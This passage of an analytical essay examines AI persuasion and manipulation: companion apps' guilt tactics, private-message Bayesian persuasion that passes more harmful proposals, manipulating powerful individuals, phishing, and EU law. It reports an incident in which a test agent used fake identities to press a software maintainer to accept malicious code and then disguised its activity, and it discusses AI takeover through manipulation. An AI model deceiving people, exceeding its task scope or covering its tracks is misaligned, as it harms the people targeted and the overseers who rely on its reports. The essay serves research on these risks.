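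So far, time and a warm manner seem to create attachment more reliably than personal data does. But the AI in these trials had no reason to use what it learned against anyone. The assistant in the eight-week field experiment had a hidden aim but was not instructed to learn what worked on each user. No published trial seems to have combined a long relationship, a memory and an aim that conflicts with the user's interests. That combination would matter most for the widow, and it would be hard to test ethically.

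### Companions that won't say goodbye

Some companion apps already use emotional pressure to keep users from leaving. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play the user on six popular apps and say goodbye after four exchanges, 200 times on each app. Across five of the apps, 37% of the replies to these goodbyes used tactics such as guilt, curiosity or neediness to keep the user there. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for wellbeing, used none of these tactics.

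The researchers then tried such replies on 1,161 people who had talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes. After a polite goodbye, people stayed for another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. When the chatbot said it had one more thing to tell them, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Curiosity explained much of this effect. People also stayed longer when the chatbot described grabbing them or pleaded with them. Anger at these replies led people to send more messages but didn't explain the extra time they stayed. Enjoyment explained none of the increase.

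Replies that play on a person's politeness and curiosity after they have decided to leave an app are manipulation under almost any definition. The harm was about 80 extra seconds in the app, and a further experiment found that the same tactics made people more likely to say they would quit it. De Freitas and colleagues used the same fixed replies on everyone, so the effect didn't depend on learning about the individual. An app that learned that one user can't resist a secret and another can't bear to seem rude could probably keep them both longer.

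The audit can't show whether a developer asked for this behaviour. Some of it may come from training on engagement, or from the romantic fiction that companion characters imitate. Meta's model, which learned to collect hearts, had the opposite fault of saying goodbye too soon. What a system learns to exploit seems to depend on what the company measures, and a company that earns money from time spent in its app has an obvious reason to measure that time.

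In the survey that Kirk and colleagues ran before their trial, 33% of British adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most of them used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT rather than specialised companions, so rules that covered only companion apps would miss most of these users. Kirk and colleagues also cite reports that as many as 70% of American teenagers have used AI companions.

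### How an average can hide the harm

A large effect on a few people barely shows in an average, as with the one resident in a hundred who had a private fear. If a system moves one user in a hundred by 50 points on a 100-point scale and doesn't affect the other 99, the average effect is 0.01 × 50, or half a point. An advertisement that moved everybody by half a point would have the same average effect. The difference would matter to the user who was moved by 50 points, even if it didn't matter to a campaign.

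A trial of ordinary size would miss both effects. If answers have a standard deviation of 30 points and each group contains 1,000 people, the margin of error on the difference between groups is about 2.6 points. A simple comparison would need about 56,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference, though adjusting for people's starting opinions would reduce that number. Comparing the spread of answers would hardly help, because moving those few people would raise the standard deviation only from 30 to about 30.4.

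A larger trial would measure the average effect more precisely, but the average still wouldn't show whose views had changed. In the British experiments, personal data added 0.43 points on average. Everyone's views could have shifted slightly, or fewer than one person in a hundred could have shifted by 50 points while the rest stayed the same. The second possibility is unlikely for political arguments based on age and party, but it is the one to worry about when a system knows about someone's debts and grief.

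Researchers could look for susceptible people in advance. If one person in five in the trial were susceptible, the average would move by 10 points, and about 140 people in each half would be enough to detect the change. But these are the people ethics committees most want to protect. Sabour and colleagues excluded volunteers with mental or physical health conditions, and so probably removed some of the people a real manipulator would look for. Williams and colleagues had the same problem with standard tests of models, which didn't detect behaviour aimed at 2% of users.

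Records of real use can reveal rare cases without putting anyone at risk, as they did in the study of Claude, but they can't show what would have happened to the same people without the chatbot.

### Whether this is a risk to society

Users also select themselves, since lonely people look for companions and people who already believe in a conspiracy look for someone to confirm it. Sharma and colleagues found that users were usually active participants who asked for confirmation and built on it, so it is wrong to blame the chatbot for every delusion in its records. But self-selection can't explain the differences between the friendly and cold versions in Kirk's trial, because the researchers assigned the versions at random. Nor does it excuse a system that makes an existing weakness worse. Casinos attract people who already like gambling, but some of them still lose more than they would have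 at home.

The causes are harder to establish. Potentially harmful conversations became more common in the feedback that Claude's users submitted between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether the model changed, its users changed, or different people started sending feedback. The claim that training models on user approval teaches them to single out vulnerable people is still based on a simulation. We know that the incentive exists and that real users reward some harmful conversations, but we don't know how often companies' existing safeguards overcome that incentive.

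A sceptic could accept all of this and reply that it describes harm to consumers and to mental health, not control over society. Most of the evidence fits that description. A man who buys a bad fitness tracker and a woman who stays in an app for an extra minute have not lost any political power. Even a million such harms are still separate injuries, like the harms from gambling.

The line is less clear when a system changes what its users want. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for fitting AI to each person, but concedes that such a system could gradually shift people's preferences in ways that profit someone else. The paper calls this "preference laundering", because the system would seem to be serving wishes that it had produced. It describes this as a risk and doesn't show that it has happened.

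Long use can also change many people in the same direction. After a month with the friendly versions, people in Kirk's trial were about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI is really conscious, although nobody had argued for that belief. A single conversation did not produce this change. If popular assistants have a similar manner, they could shift public opinion on whether AI deserves rights without any propagandist planning it. However, the shift would come from a manner that millions of people encounter, not from a system that had discovered each person's weaknesses.

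## What private messages can do to a group that public messages cannot

Most research on AI persuasion measures changes in individuals and adds them up. A distinct effect on the group would have to be more than that sum. One possible example comes from economic theory, in which a sender who tells different voters different things can win more votes than one who tells everyone the same thing, without misleading any single voter more often. But public messages also have a power that private ones lack, because everyone who receives one knows that the others have received it too.

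### Persuading people who know what the sender wants

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2009), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, asked when one person can change another's decision just by choosing what information the other gets. The recipient in this theory is hard to fool because they know what the sender wants and how the sender decides what to reveal. They also update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence.

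*Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) explains the theory through its original example, a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The law requires him to disclose anything he finds that helps the defence, but he decides which tests to order and what to ask the witnesses. If he picks investigations that always incriminate the guilty and sometimes incriminate the innocent, he gets more convictions than he would from full investigations, even though the judge understands exactly what he is doing.

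Arieli and Babichenko (2019), in *Private Bayesian persuasion*, studied a sender who can send each member of a group a separate, private message.

### Three voters and a car ban

Kerman, Herings and Karos (2020), in *Persuading Strategic Voters*, show how private messages can affect a vote. In their example, a government wants to ban cars on certain days, whether or not the ban would benefit society, and needs the support of two out of three committee members. Everyone initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the ban would be good, and each member will vote for it only if they come to think the chance is at least 50%. Without more information, they all vote against it.

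It helps to imagine 100 such bans, of which 30 are good and 70 are harmful.

1. *Full information.* The government publishes an honest study of every ban. The 30 good ones pass.
2. *One public message.* The government commissions a biased study that recommends all the good bans and some of the harmful ones. Members will follow a recommendation only if at least half of the recommended bans are good, so the study can recommend 30 harmful bans and no more. Sixty bans pass.
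3. *Private messages.* The limit of 30 false recommendations applies to each member separately, so the government has 90 to hand out. The public study spends three of them on each harmful ban, although two votes are enough. The government now sends a false recommendation to only two members, picked at random, and advises the third to vote against. Its 90 false recommendations therefore stretch to 45 harmful bans, and 75 bans pass.

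The same steps work as probabilities. If the study recommends a harmful ban with probability *q*, a member who sees a recommendation thinks that the ban is good with probability

0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7*q*)

This is at least 0.5 as long as *q* is at most 3/7 (0.3 ÷ 0.7). *Algorithmic Aspects of Private Bayesian Persuasion* (Babichenko and Barman, 2017) calls this limit a person's persuasion level, the highest probability with which the sender can "lie" to them and still have them follow the advice. With a public study, the ban passes with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6.

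With private messages, the government misleads two of the three members in 9/14 of the harmful cases. Each member receives a false recommendation in 9/14 × 2/3 = 3/7 of those cases, as before. But the ban now passes with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 9/14 = 0.75.

The advantage grows with the size of the group. If *n* people vote and a proposal needs *k* votes, the best private plan wins with probability

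0.3 × (*n* + *k*) ÷ *k*

For 101 voters who need 51 votes, the probability is 0.3 × 152 ÷ 51, or about 0.89. In a very large electorate, *n* is almost twice *k*, so the probability approaches 0.3 × 3 = 0.9.

With either the public study or the private messages, each voter backs the proposal 60% of the time and is wrong to do so in half of those cases, so an experiment that measured average persuasion would find no difference between them. But with private messages, the committee passes 45 harmful bans instead of 30, and a very large electorate would pass almost 60. The method resembles gerrymandering, in which a party draws district boundaries to win many seats narrowly and waste few votes on landslides.

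The government gains from private messages only by coordinating who hears what, which again makes central control part of the danger. If it instead decides independently whether to send each of the three members a false recommendation, with probability 3/7, the ban passes only about 58% of the time, slightly less than with a public study. In a large electorate, independent messages would be nearly useless, because only about three voters in seven would back each harmful ban, and almost all of those bans would fail.

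Private messages can do even more when voters want different things. *Persuading Voters in District-based Elections* (2020) gives an example with seven voters and two candidates in which the sender can always get their candidate elected with private messages but never with public ones.

### When the plan breaks down

The plan works only if the government sticks to it. Once the government finds that a ban is harmful, it will be tempted to recommend the ban to everyone. Members who expected that would ignore all its recommendations, and no ban would pass. *Persuading Voters* (Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti, 2019) cites reputation as one reason a sender might keep to a plan, since it may need people to believe it again. A popular assistant that advises the same users for years has more of a reputation to protect than an anonymous chat window on a site about local bills.

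Few real voters know a sender's plan. If voters believed whatever they read, the government could win all 100 votes by recommending every ban to everybody, and would gain nothing from private messages. Private messages help the sender only when voters are sceptical enough to limit how often it can mislead them.

The plan would also fail if committee members considered when their own votes matter. Suppose a member receives a recommendation. If the ban is good, the other two have one as well, and the ban will pass whatever she does. If it is harmful, only one other member has a recommendation, and her own vote decides the result. Her vote matters only when the ban is harmful, so she should vote against it. Economists call this the swing voter's curse.

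The government can avoid the curse by sending its false recommendations to one more voter than it needs, so that no single vote is decisive. In a committee of three this means misleading everybody, which brings the government back to 60%. In a large electorate, misleading one extra voter makes almost no difference to its result.

| Voters | Votes needed | Public message | Private messages | Private messages, strategic voters |
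|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 60% | 75% | 60% |
| 5 | 3 | 60% | 80% | 67.5% |
| 101 | 51 | 60% | 89.4% | 88.3% |
| 10,001 | 5,001 | 60% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

Conversation between members is a more serious obstacle. The government advises a member to vote against a ban only when the ban is harmful, so if the three members show each other their messages, they can infer from a single "against" that the ban is harmful. Only the 30 good bans then pass, half as many as with the public study, so a sender who expects people to compare messages would do better with a public one.

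In a committee of three, the government loses the advantage of private messages if just two members share everything they receive. Those two will vote the same way and form a majority, so the government in effect faces a single voter, from whom it can get at most 60%.

Comparing messages with friends protects a large electorate much less. Suppose 100 of the 101 voters pair off and compare messages, and the sender knows who is paired with whom. It can treat each pair as one person with two votes, and it still wins about 89% of the time. *Persuading Communicating Voters* (Kerman and Tenev, 2022) finds that the sender often loses nothing when people see only their immediate neighbours' messages. *Persuasion Gains and Losses from Peer Communication* (Kerman, Tenev and Zabarnyi) finds that extra connections even help the sender in some networks. Voters need somewhere to compare messages from across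 the whole town, such as a local forum. Even a forum may fail if the sender advises people to vote against by sending them nothing, because they then have no message to post.

Castiglioni and colleagues prove that, under common voting rules, a computer can efficiently find the best plan for what to tell each voter privately, while finding even a roughly optimal public message can be intractable. A real campaign would have more trouble learning what voters already believe, what would change their minds and whom they talk to. The theory offers limited guidance to such a campaign. Kamenica complained in 2019 that papers on persuading voters added up to "a laundry list of results rather than a coherent picture". The car ban example shows that a group effect is possible, but it is not evidence that any campaign has produced one.

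### Keeping opinion divided

In the car-ban example, harmful bans pass by the smallest possible majority. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) gives a different reason why a powerful group might want opinion to be closely divided. In its model, a ruling elite needs majority support for whichever of two policies it currently prefers. The elite can pay to shift public opinion, but large shifts cost disproportionately more than small ones. If circumstances change, it may want the opposite policy next year. Keeping the public divided helps the elite prepare for this, because it can then get a majority for either policy by changing very few people's minds.

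Suppose 80% of the public supports the policy that the elite wants now, there is an even chance that it will want the other one next year, and moving opinion by *x* points costs *x*². If the elite waits, it has a one-in-two chance of needing to move opinion by 30 points, at an expected cost of ½ × 30² = 450. If it moves opinion *x* points towards the middle now, the expected cost is

*x*² + ½ × (30 − *x*)²

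This is lowest when *x* is 10, at 100 + ½ × 400 = 300. So the elite pays to cut support for its own current policy from 80% to 70%, provided getting its way next year is worth more than 900. As persuasion gets cheaper, elites intervene from more starting points, and opinion moves towards an even split faster.

Competition can reverse this. When two opposed elites take turns in power, an evenly divided public is also easy for the rival to win over, so the elite in power may build a majority so large that its rival won't pay to overturn it. Suppose winning is worth 400 to the rival and moving opinion *x* points again costs *x*². The rival will then move opinion by at most 20 points, so a majority of 70% is safe. If AI makes persuasion four times cheaper, the rival can afford 40 points, and only a majority of 90% is safe. If it becomes 16 times cheaper, no majority is safe. In Kunievsky's simulations,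 both elites keep the public evenly divided when persuasion is cheap enough, but the public can end up more united when persuasion costs more.

Kunievsky uses "polarisation" to mean only that the two sides are close in number. Two halves of a town that mildly disagree about a tax are as polarised in this sense as two halves that hate each other. The result also doesn't depend on messages being private, since television would serve the elite just as well if it were equally cheap and precise. The model therefore gives more reason to worry about cheap persuasion controlled by a few people than about individual conversations. It also assumes that AI will make persuasion much cheaper, which is doubtful as long as most of the cost comes from finding people willing to talk to a campaign's chatbot.

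### What only a public message can do

Some political acts make sense only if other people join in. Suppose each household in a town would refuse to pay the water tax if it expected most of the others to refuse, because the council can't take everyone to court. A chatbot could privately persuade every household that the tax is unjust and still not start a boycott, because no household would know that the others had been persuaded. A speech calling for a boycott at a packed town meeting could start one without changing anyone's opinion of the tax, because everyone there would see that the others had heard it too.

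The political scientist Michael Chwe argued in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that ceremonies, rallies and mass advertising work partly by creating common knowledge of this kind. Some products appeal more when other people use them too, and Chwe found that their makers tended to advertise during the most popular television programmes and paid more per viewer to do so. If advertisements worked on each viewer separately, a million people watching one programme would be worth no more to these advertisers than a million spread over twenty.

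Propaganda can also display power without persuading anyone. In *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015), the political scientist Haifeng Huang argued that authoritarian governments produce so much propaganda, even though few people believe it, to show their strength, since only a strong government can make everyone sit through it. In Huang's survey of Chinese university students, those who knew the state's political messages better were not more satisfied with the government, but they thought it was better at keeping order and were less willing to join in dissent.

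A private message mostly lacks both of these effects. A chatbot can tell the widow that the whole town opposes the water tax, but its claim is her only evidence. A swarm of AI accounts can fake a crowd, but only where people will see it. And when a private campaign is expensive, the people it might impress can't see most of what was spent.

Private messages can still intimidate people. In January 2014, during the protests in Kyiv, people near the clashes received a text message saying they were registered as participants in a mass disturbance. It showed each of them the sender's power. But thousands of people received the same message at about the same time and the press soon reported it, so the threat quickly became public, and the protests continued.

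Private messages are therefore better suited to stopping people from acting together than to helping them do so. To prevent the boycott, a council could have a chatbot tell each household, in confidence, that most of its neighbours had already agreed to pay. Every household that believed this would pay too, even if all of them would have preferred to refuse together. If the council put the same claim on a poster, people who had not agreed to pay could say so publicly, which would discredit the claim.

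### Promises that nobody else hears

People who make claims in public can also be questioned about them. Suppose the water users tell pensioners that the old pipes are fine and nobody will have to pay for new ones, but tell parents worried about brown tap water that defeating the tax will allow the pipes to be replaced sooner. At a public meeting, somebody would ask which was true. In private, both promises can succeed, and the campaign can win a majority that does not agree on what it voted for. The town then has no shared promise to hold the winners to.

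Politicians can get some of the same benefit in public by being vague. Castiglioni and colleagues describe a candidate who holds one of three possible positions, A, B or C, each favoured by a different one of three voters. A candidate who reveals the position pleases only one voter and loses. If the candidate announces only that the position is not B, the voters who want A and C each see an even chance of getting their way, so both prefer the candidate to a rival whom all three mildly dislike. The candidate wins every time with a true, public statement. However, opponents can attack the statement for being vague and demand a clear answer.

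Opponents can't rebut a message they never see. In Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, the Vote Leave campaign used Facebook to show different advertisements to different people. Some warned about immigration, while others appealed to people who cared about animals. The public got a proper look at them only in July 2018, two years after the vote, when a parliamentary committee published copies obtained from Facebook. The Remain campaign could argue against Vote Leave's general case, but it couldn't correct a particular advertisement for the people who had seen it.

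Private messages weaken one of the usual defences against propaganda, which is that competing campaigns will correct each other. Kamenica describes a theorem that partly supports this defence. If each sender can add any available information to what the others reveal, competition never leaves the audience with strictly less information than collusion would. But a campaign can hardly work out what to add if it doesn't know what a person has already been told in private.

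A notice telling the widow who sent a message and why she received it would help her but not the sender's rivals. Verfassungsblog's *Our Minds, Monitored and Manipulated* (2022) argues that such notices put the burden on the recipient, who may lack the time or knowledge to use them.

Sceptics can reply that few messages sent to large numbers of people stay private. Voters take screenshots, and two are enough to expose contradictory promises. Canvassers hear from voters what the other side has been saying, and journalists collect examples. In 2012, a bartender secretly recorded Mitt Romney telling donors that 47% of Americans depended on government, and the remark became one of the best known of that year's presidential campaign. From 2017, the news organisation ProPublica used a browser extension to collect the political advertisements that Facebook showed to thousands of volunteers.

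The overall effect of a campaign message also depends partly on whether the people who like it or the people who dislike it talk about it more, as Egorov, Guriev and colleagues (2025) point out in *I'd Be Surprisingly Good for You*. Their randomised experiment during Argentina's 2023 presidential election varied both whether voters received campaign information directly and whether it could reach them through others. A campaign that tests its private messages only on their recipients could miss a backlash among those recipients' friends.

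This reply is stronger for advertisements than for conversations. Thousands of people may receive the same advertisement, so a few copies show what the campaign told them. A chatbot can word the same false promise differently for everyone, and its owner can dismiss any one screenshot as a mistake or a forgery, or blame the user for prompting it. The most revealing conversations are also those that people least want to publish. The widow might happily share a leaflet about hosepipes, but not an exchange in which she admitted that she lies awake over money. Platforms can also block outside access. ProPublica's extension stopped working properly in early 2019, after Facebook changed its site in ways that blocked such tools.

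The chance of exposure also depends on how many people receive the messages. If one recipient in a thousand passes a message to a journalist, journalists will receive about 100 messages from a campaign aimed at 100,000 people. If the campaign is aimed at 40 people, there is about a 4% chance that a journalist will receive any.

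## Manipulating a few people who hold power

A private campaign with 40 targets will probably stay hidden, but it achieves little unless those people can do things that ordinary voters can't, as officials, executives, security staff and the maintainers of critical software often can. Someone who manipulates the right person doesn't need to shift public opinion, so the evidence that AI barely moves elections doesn't count against this danger.

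The argument for taking this risk seriously depends on three conditions. The AI must be able to manipulate the person (ability), it must reach them and get them to listen (access), and the person must be in a position to do serious damage (harm). An AI that is very good at manipulation would still fail without access, for example if a minister's secretary deleted its emails.

### Five councillors or ten million voters

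Suppose a board of five councillors makes the final decision on the water tax, and they favour it by 3 to 2. The water users can defeat the tax by changing one vote. If they changed two, the vote would be 4 to 1 against, and the tax would still fail if one councillor changed back.

In a national referendum, the one-point push on every voter from the earlier example would defeat a tax with 50.5% support but would not change the result if support were 55%.

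The same push would hardly affect the board. If each of the three councillors who support the tax independently switches with probability *p*, the chance that at least one switches is 1 − (1 − *p*)³, and the chance that at least two do is 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

| Chance that each councillor switches | At least one switches | At least two switch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 27% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 87.5% | 50% |

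To manipulate the board, the water users therefore need much more influence over each person than a national campaign needs over each voter. But they have only three people to target and can spend months on each.

They also risk exposure. If each councillor has a 20% chance of reporting the approach, contacting all three gives a 49% chance that at least one will. Contacting only the one who is already wavering would be safer. Personal data could help a good deal in identifying her, even if it does little to improve the argument she then hears.

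### Routes to power through other people

In the December essay, Linch argues that many of the earliest and most likely ways for AI systems to seize control from humanity would rely on superhuman manipulation. An AI without soldiers or factories needs people to act for it. Linch's standard for superhuman ability includes being much better than Zhou Enlai at diplomacy and than Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, at corporate politics. Both skills involve dealing with small numbers of powerful people.

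For Linch, persuasion also includes changing what people expect others to do. If an AI convinces each general that all the others support a coup, they may all join in, which would make the claim true. Private messages are usually bad at getting people to act together, but they might work on generals, who can't safely ask one another about a coup and so can't easily discover the lie.

After news that AI was speeding up AI research, Linch later came to think it somewhat less likely that superhuman persuasion would arrive before AI could do all of that research itself. An AI that capable might have routes to power other than manipulation.

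*Risks from AI persuasion* is mainly about society at large and is less alarmed. It guesses that persuasion is perhaps a tenth as large a threat as the standard kind of alignment failure, in which a capable AI seeks power for goals its developers never intended. (It adds that a quarter of such scenarios might still involve persuasion on the scale of a whole society.)

Its main reason for concern is that persuaders have always had too little time to spend with each person. Friends and partners probably influence people's views far more than advertisements do, but no campaign can provide every voter with a friend, and AI might remove that limit.

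This reasoning works less well for a handful of powerful people, because lobbyists, con artists and spies already spend months or years on a single target. AI makes matters worse only if it manipulates people better than these human manipulators do, tries it on far more people, or starts from a position of trust that outsiders rarely reach. The danger is also different from mass propaganda but not new, since it looks more like espionage and fraud.

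*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that AI would not have to be much more persuasive than people to gain power. Historical figures have risen to control whole countries, so a superintelligent AI could choose one or more human proxies and help them do the same, though the essay expects an AI to find quicker routes. It also reports an objection from the author's friend that power works like an efficient market and that societies resist when something strange happens.

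We may also overestimate how much political talent matters, because we remember the people who succeeded and forget those with similar gifts who tried at the wrong moment. Backing several proxies would make the plan less vulnerable to bad luck, because only one has to succeed, but each extra proxy could expose it.

### Deceiving one person

Attackers often get into an organisation through phishing emails, which trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. In a 2024 experiment with 101 volunteers, Fred Heiding and colleagues found that about 12% clicked the link in a generic phishing email. When AI wrote the email using public information about the person, 54% clicked, the same share as for emails written by human experts.

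The groups were small, the volunteers weren't guarding anything important, and clicking a link is not the same as giving up a password. But the gap is still far larger than the 0.43 points that personal data added to political conversations. Better writing may explain some of it, but the task is also different. A political message has to change what someone thinks, while a phishing email only has to look genuine. Knowing where someone works makes it much easier to fake an email from a colleague, but adds little to an argument about tax.

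AI only matched the experts, so the experiment is evidence that AI makes these attacks cheaper, not that it makes them more effective than experts' attacks. Cheaper attacks let an attacker target more people, which matters when one success is enough. If 20 employees have access to the same system, and each has an independent 10% chance of falling for an email, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Grant Ho and colleagues sent simulated phishing emails to more than 19,500 staff of a Californian hospital system over eight months, and more than half of the staff clicked at least once.

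A longer deception may require the AI to hide what it is. In *RealityTest* (2026), AISI researchers showed 784 people from 49 countries the last turn of a conversation and asked what they would say next to find out whether they were talking to an AI. People asked directly in only 31% of the replies. They were less likely to do so in dating scenarios, probably because the question could offend a real match. An official might hesitate for the same reason to ask someone who seems to work in another department.

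The researchers then directly questioned 17 text models that were playing roles such as a bank's customer service agent, with no instructions about revealing their identity. The share of answers disclosing that the model was an AI ranged from 8% to 92%, depending on the model. For six speech models, it ranged from 10% to 57%.

Given a single instruction to hide the truth, even the best models admitted to being AI less than 30% of the time. Evasive answers counted as failures to admit it, so these figures don't measure how often a model would pass for human. But asking a model whether it is AI is clearly a poor defence against someone who controls its instructions.

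### A test that reached real people

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to manipulate a real person who controlled what went into a public open-source software project. AISI was testing whether AI models could break into a simulated computer network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to solve the task by getting malicious code into the project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code.

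The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered carrying on under a new identity.

AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models, and in ten runs an agent acted against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, and an OpenAI model did so in one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the same figure for Mythos 5. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

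Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but the conditions were unusual. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made it look as if the agent could complete the task only by going beyond its intended scope. The incident therefore shows that such behaviour is possible, but it is weak evidence of how common it would be in ordinary use.

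The agent may also have believed that nobody real was involved. To examine this, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, though its justifications were invalid. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

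Getting access was easy because open-source projects accept contributions from strangers. The possible harm was serious, since malicious code in a project can reach everyone who installs it. But the agent failed to persuade the maintainer. It had tried to create the kind of fake consensus that a swarm of AI accounts might create, but on a small scale and for just one person.

People have succeeded with this approach. In 2022, XZ Utils, a compression tool found in most versions of Linux, had only one maintainer. Several accounts that were probably fake complained to him that he was too slow. He was overstretched and had mentioned problems with his mental health, and he gradually handed control to a helpful contributor who used the name Jia Tan. In early 2024, Jia Tan released versions containing a hidden way into other people's computers. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered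 it after noticing that logins took about half a second longer than they should.

Whoever ran that operation needed more than two years of patience but no superhuman ability. An AI could sustain the same effort with thousands of maintainers at once, so for these targets, the limited time a human manipulator can give each person does matter.

### Colleagues, repeated approvals and people on their guard

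Sceptics can point out that the maintainer in the AISI incident refused. People with power are used to strangers who want something from them, and their organisations often require several people to approve an important action. If an action needs *k* approvals, and each approver independently falls for the deception with probability *p*, the attack succeeds with probability *p*ᵏ. If *p* is 50%, the attack has a one in two chance of success with one approver and a one in eight chance with three.

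Requiring repeated approvals also helps, because someone who agrees on Monday and must confirm on Thursday has time to think and ask around, and persuasion tends to fade. But *Risks from AI persuasion* argues that a system doesn't need to convince people permanently if it can get them to trust it above other sources and come back to it before the effect wears off.

Some powerful people have nobody checking their work, as was the case for the sole maintainer of XZ Utils. AISI also warns that several of the agents' attempts in July nearly succeeded, and that vigilant people stopped them where there was no reliable technical barrier.

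Attackers can also fake the checks that people use to detect deception. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering company Arup suspected that an email about a secret payment was a scam. A video call with people who appeared to be the company's finance chief and several colleagues removed the doubt, but they were all deepfakes. The employee then sent about $25 million in 15 transfers, and could have stopped before any of them.

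The sceptics have a stronger case about AI's ability to manipulate. AI beat champion debaters at persuading survey participants, but those participants had little reason to resist, and Linch still rated AI below professionals at persuading people in the wider world. *Risks from AI persuasion* adds that, over the course of evolution, people who were easy to manipulate would have lost out to those who weren't, so we shouldn't expect untrusted strangers to have easy ways of controlling us.

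The same essay sets a demanding test for highly competent persuasion. An AI passes if people who are warned that it may lie to them, and who then talk to it for as long as they like, have an even chance of trusting it above their other sources for the next few days. The essay gave a 15% chance that such an AI would be possible at least a year before AI that can plan strategically over long periods, but called its numbers "very made-up". No published experiment seems to have shown persuasion close to this strong.

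But powerful people may not be on their guard with the AI they use every day. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that people will have good reasons to trust what a capable AI tells them, as they would not with a salesman. Whether they are manipulated then depends on whether they notice that something is wrong and look into it. A head of security who has followed her assistant's advice 500 times, and been right to, has little reason to suspect it the 501st time. The evolutionary argument gives little reason to think she is protected, because it applies to strangers.

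Rulers and executives have always had trusted advisers with aims of their own, and a sceptic can argue that it is hard to name a disaster that an AI could talk them into and a human adviser could not. This is a good argument as long as the advisers differ. Human advisers compete for influence and have reasons to expose one another's bad advice, but if they all consult the same assistant, they may all make the same mistake. Suppose a decision needs approval from three people, and an attacker has a one in two chance of misleading each of them. The attack has a one in eight chance of getting past all three if they judge independently, but that could rise to one in two if they all rely on the same assistant.

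## Whether laws and safeguards need to treat the two differently

Only some remedies for propaganda work well on personalised manipulation, which suggests that it is more than a cheaper form of propaganda. Giving everyone the same short warning about AI persuasion roughly halved its effect in two experiments. But remedies that rely on outsiders seeing a message work much less well when everyone receives a different one. European law already makes some allowance for this.

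### Whom European law protects

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned certain uses of AI since February 2025. The first ban covers manipulation and applies when four conditions are all met.

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by seriously impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
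4. The result is significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to be.

Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an amendment in July 2026 delayed other parts of the Act but did not roll back anything already in force.

The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* interpret the ban to mean that manipulation can be illegal even if the victim notices it, as Klenk would want, and even if nobody intended it. The guidelines mention systems that learn manipulative techniques from human feedback, as happened in the simulation by Williams and colleagues.

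The guidelines also change the legal test when manipulation is personalised. Regulators normally consider how a technique would affect an average member of the targeted group. If the manipulation is so tailored that this is difficult, they may consider its effect on a specific person instead. A company therefore couldn't escape the ban by showing that the average pensioner would have ignored a message written to exploit one widow's fears.

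The condition about harm makes the ban much weaker against political manipulation. The main harms in the guidelines are physical, psychological, financial and economic, with harm to society as a possible addition. If the widow's assistant used her worries about money to sell her a worthless investment, the ban would probably apply. If it used the same worries to turn her against the water tax, she might even save £120 a year, and it would be hard to show that she or any other voter in the town had suffered significant harm.

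A second ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or specific social or economic situation. The Commission doesn't count loneliness as such a situation, because anyone can be lonely, but the first ban may still cover systems that exploit lonely people. Both bans mainly protect individuals.

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) focuses more on society. Developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The code defines harmful manipulation as distorting behaviour or beliefs by targeting "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". It lists personalised targeting as one possible method and highlights long conversations and influence that people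 can't reasonably detect.

This definition covers both a slanted chatbot with millions of users and the manipulation of a single head of security. It doesn't cover the widow unless the system targets many people like her. The definition also weakens Rosenberg's complaint that policymakers think mainly about fake content, because the code mentions conversation as a means of manipulation.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, also protects the population as a whole. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce several risks, including harm to civic discourse and elections. In December 2024 the European Commission began investigating whether TikTok had done enough to assess and reduce these risks around Romania's presidential election. This duty suits the fear that someone could control a channel many people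 share, because the company must consider the effect of its whole service even if no individual user can show harm. But the duty covers a chatbot only if the chatbot counts as a platform or a search engine.

The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since October 2025, protects both individuals and public scrutiny of campaigns. To protect individuals, it allows advertisers to use personal data to target political messages online only if they collected the data from the person and obtained separate, explicit consent. It also requires labels naming the sponsor and a public repository of online political advertisements, which lets rivals and journalists see what a campaign has told other people. Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising on their services in the EU.

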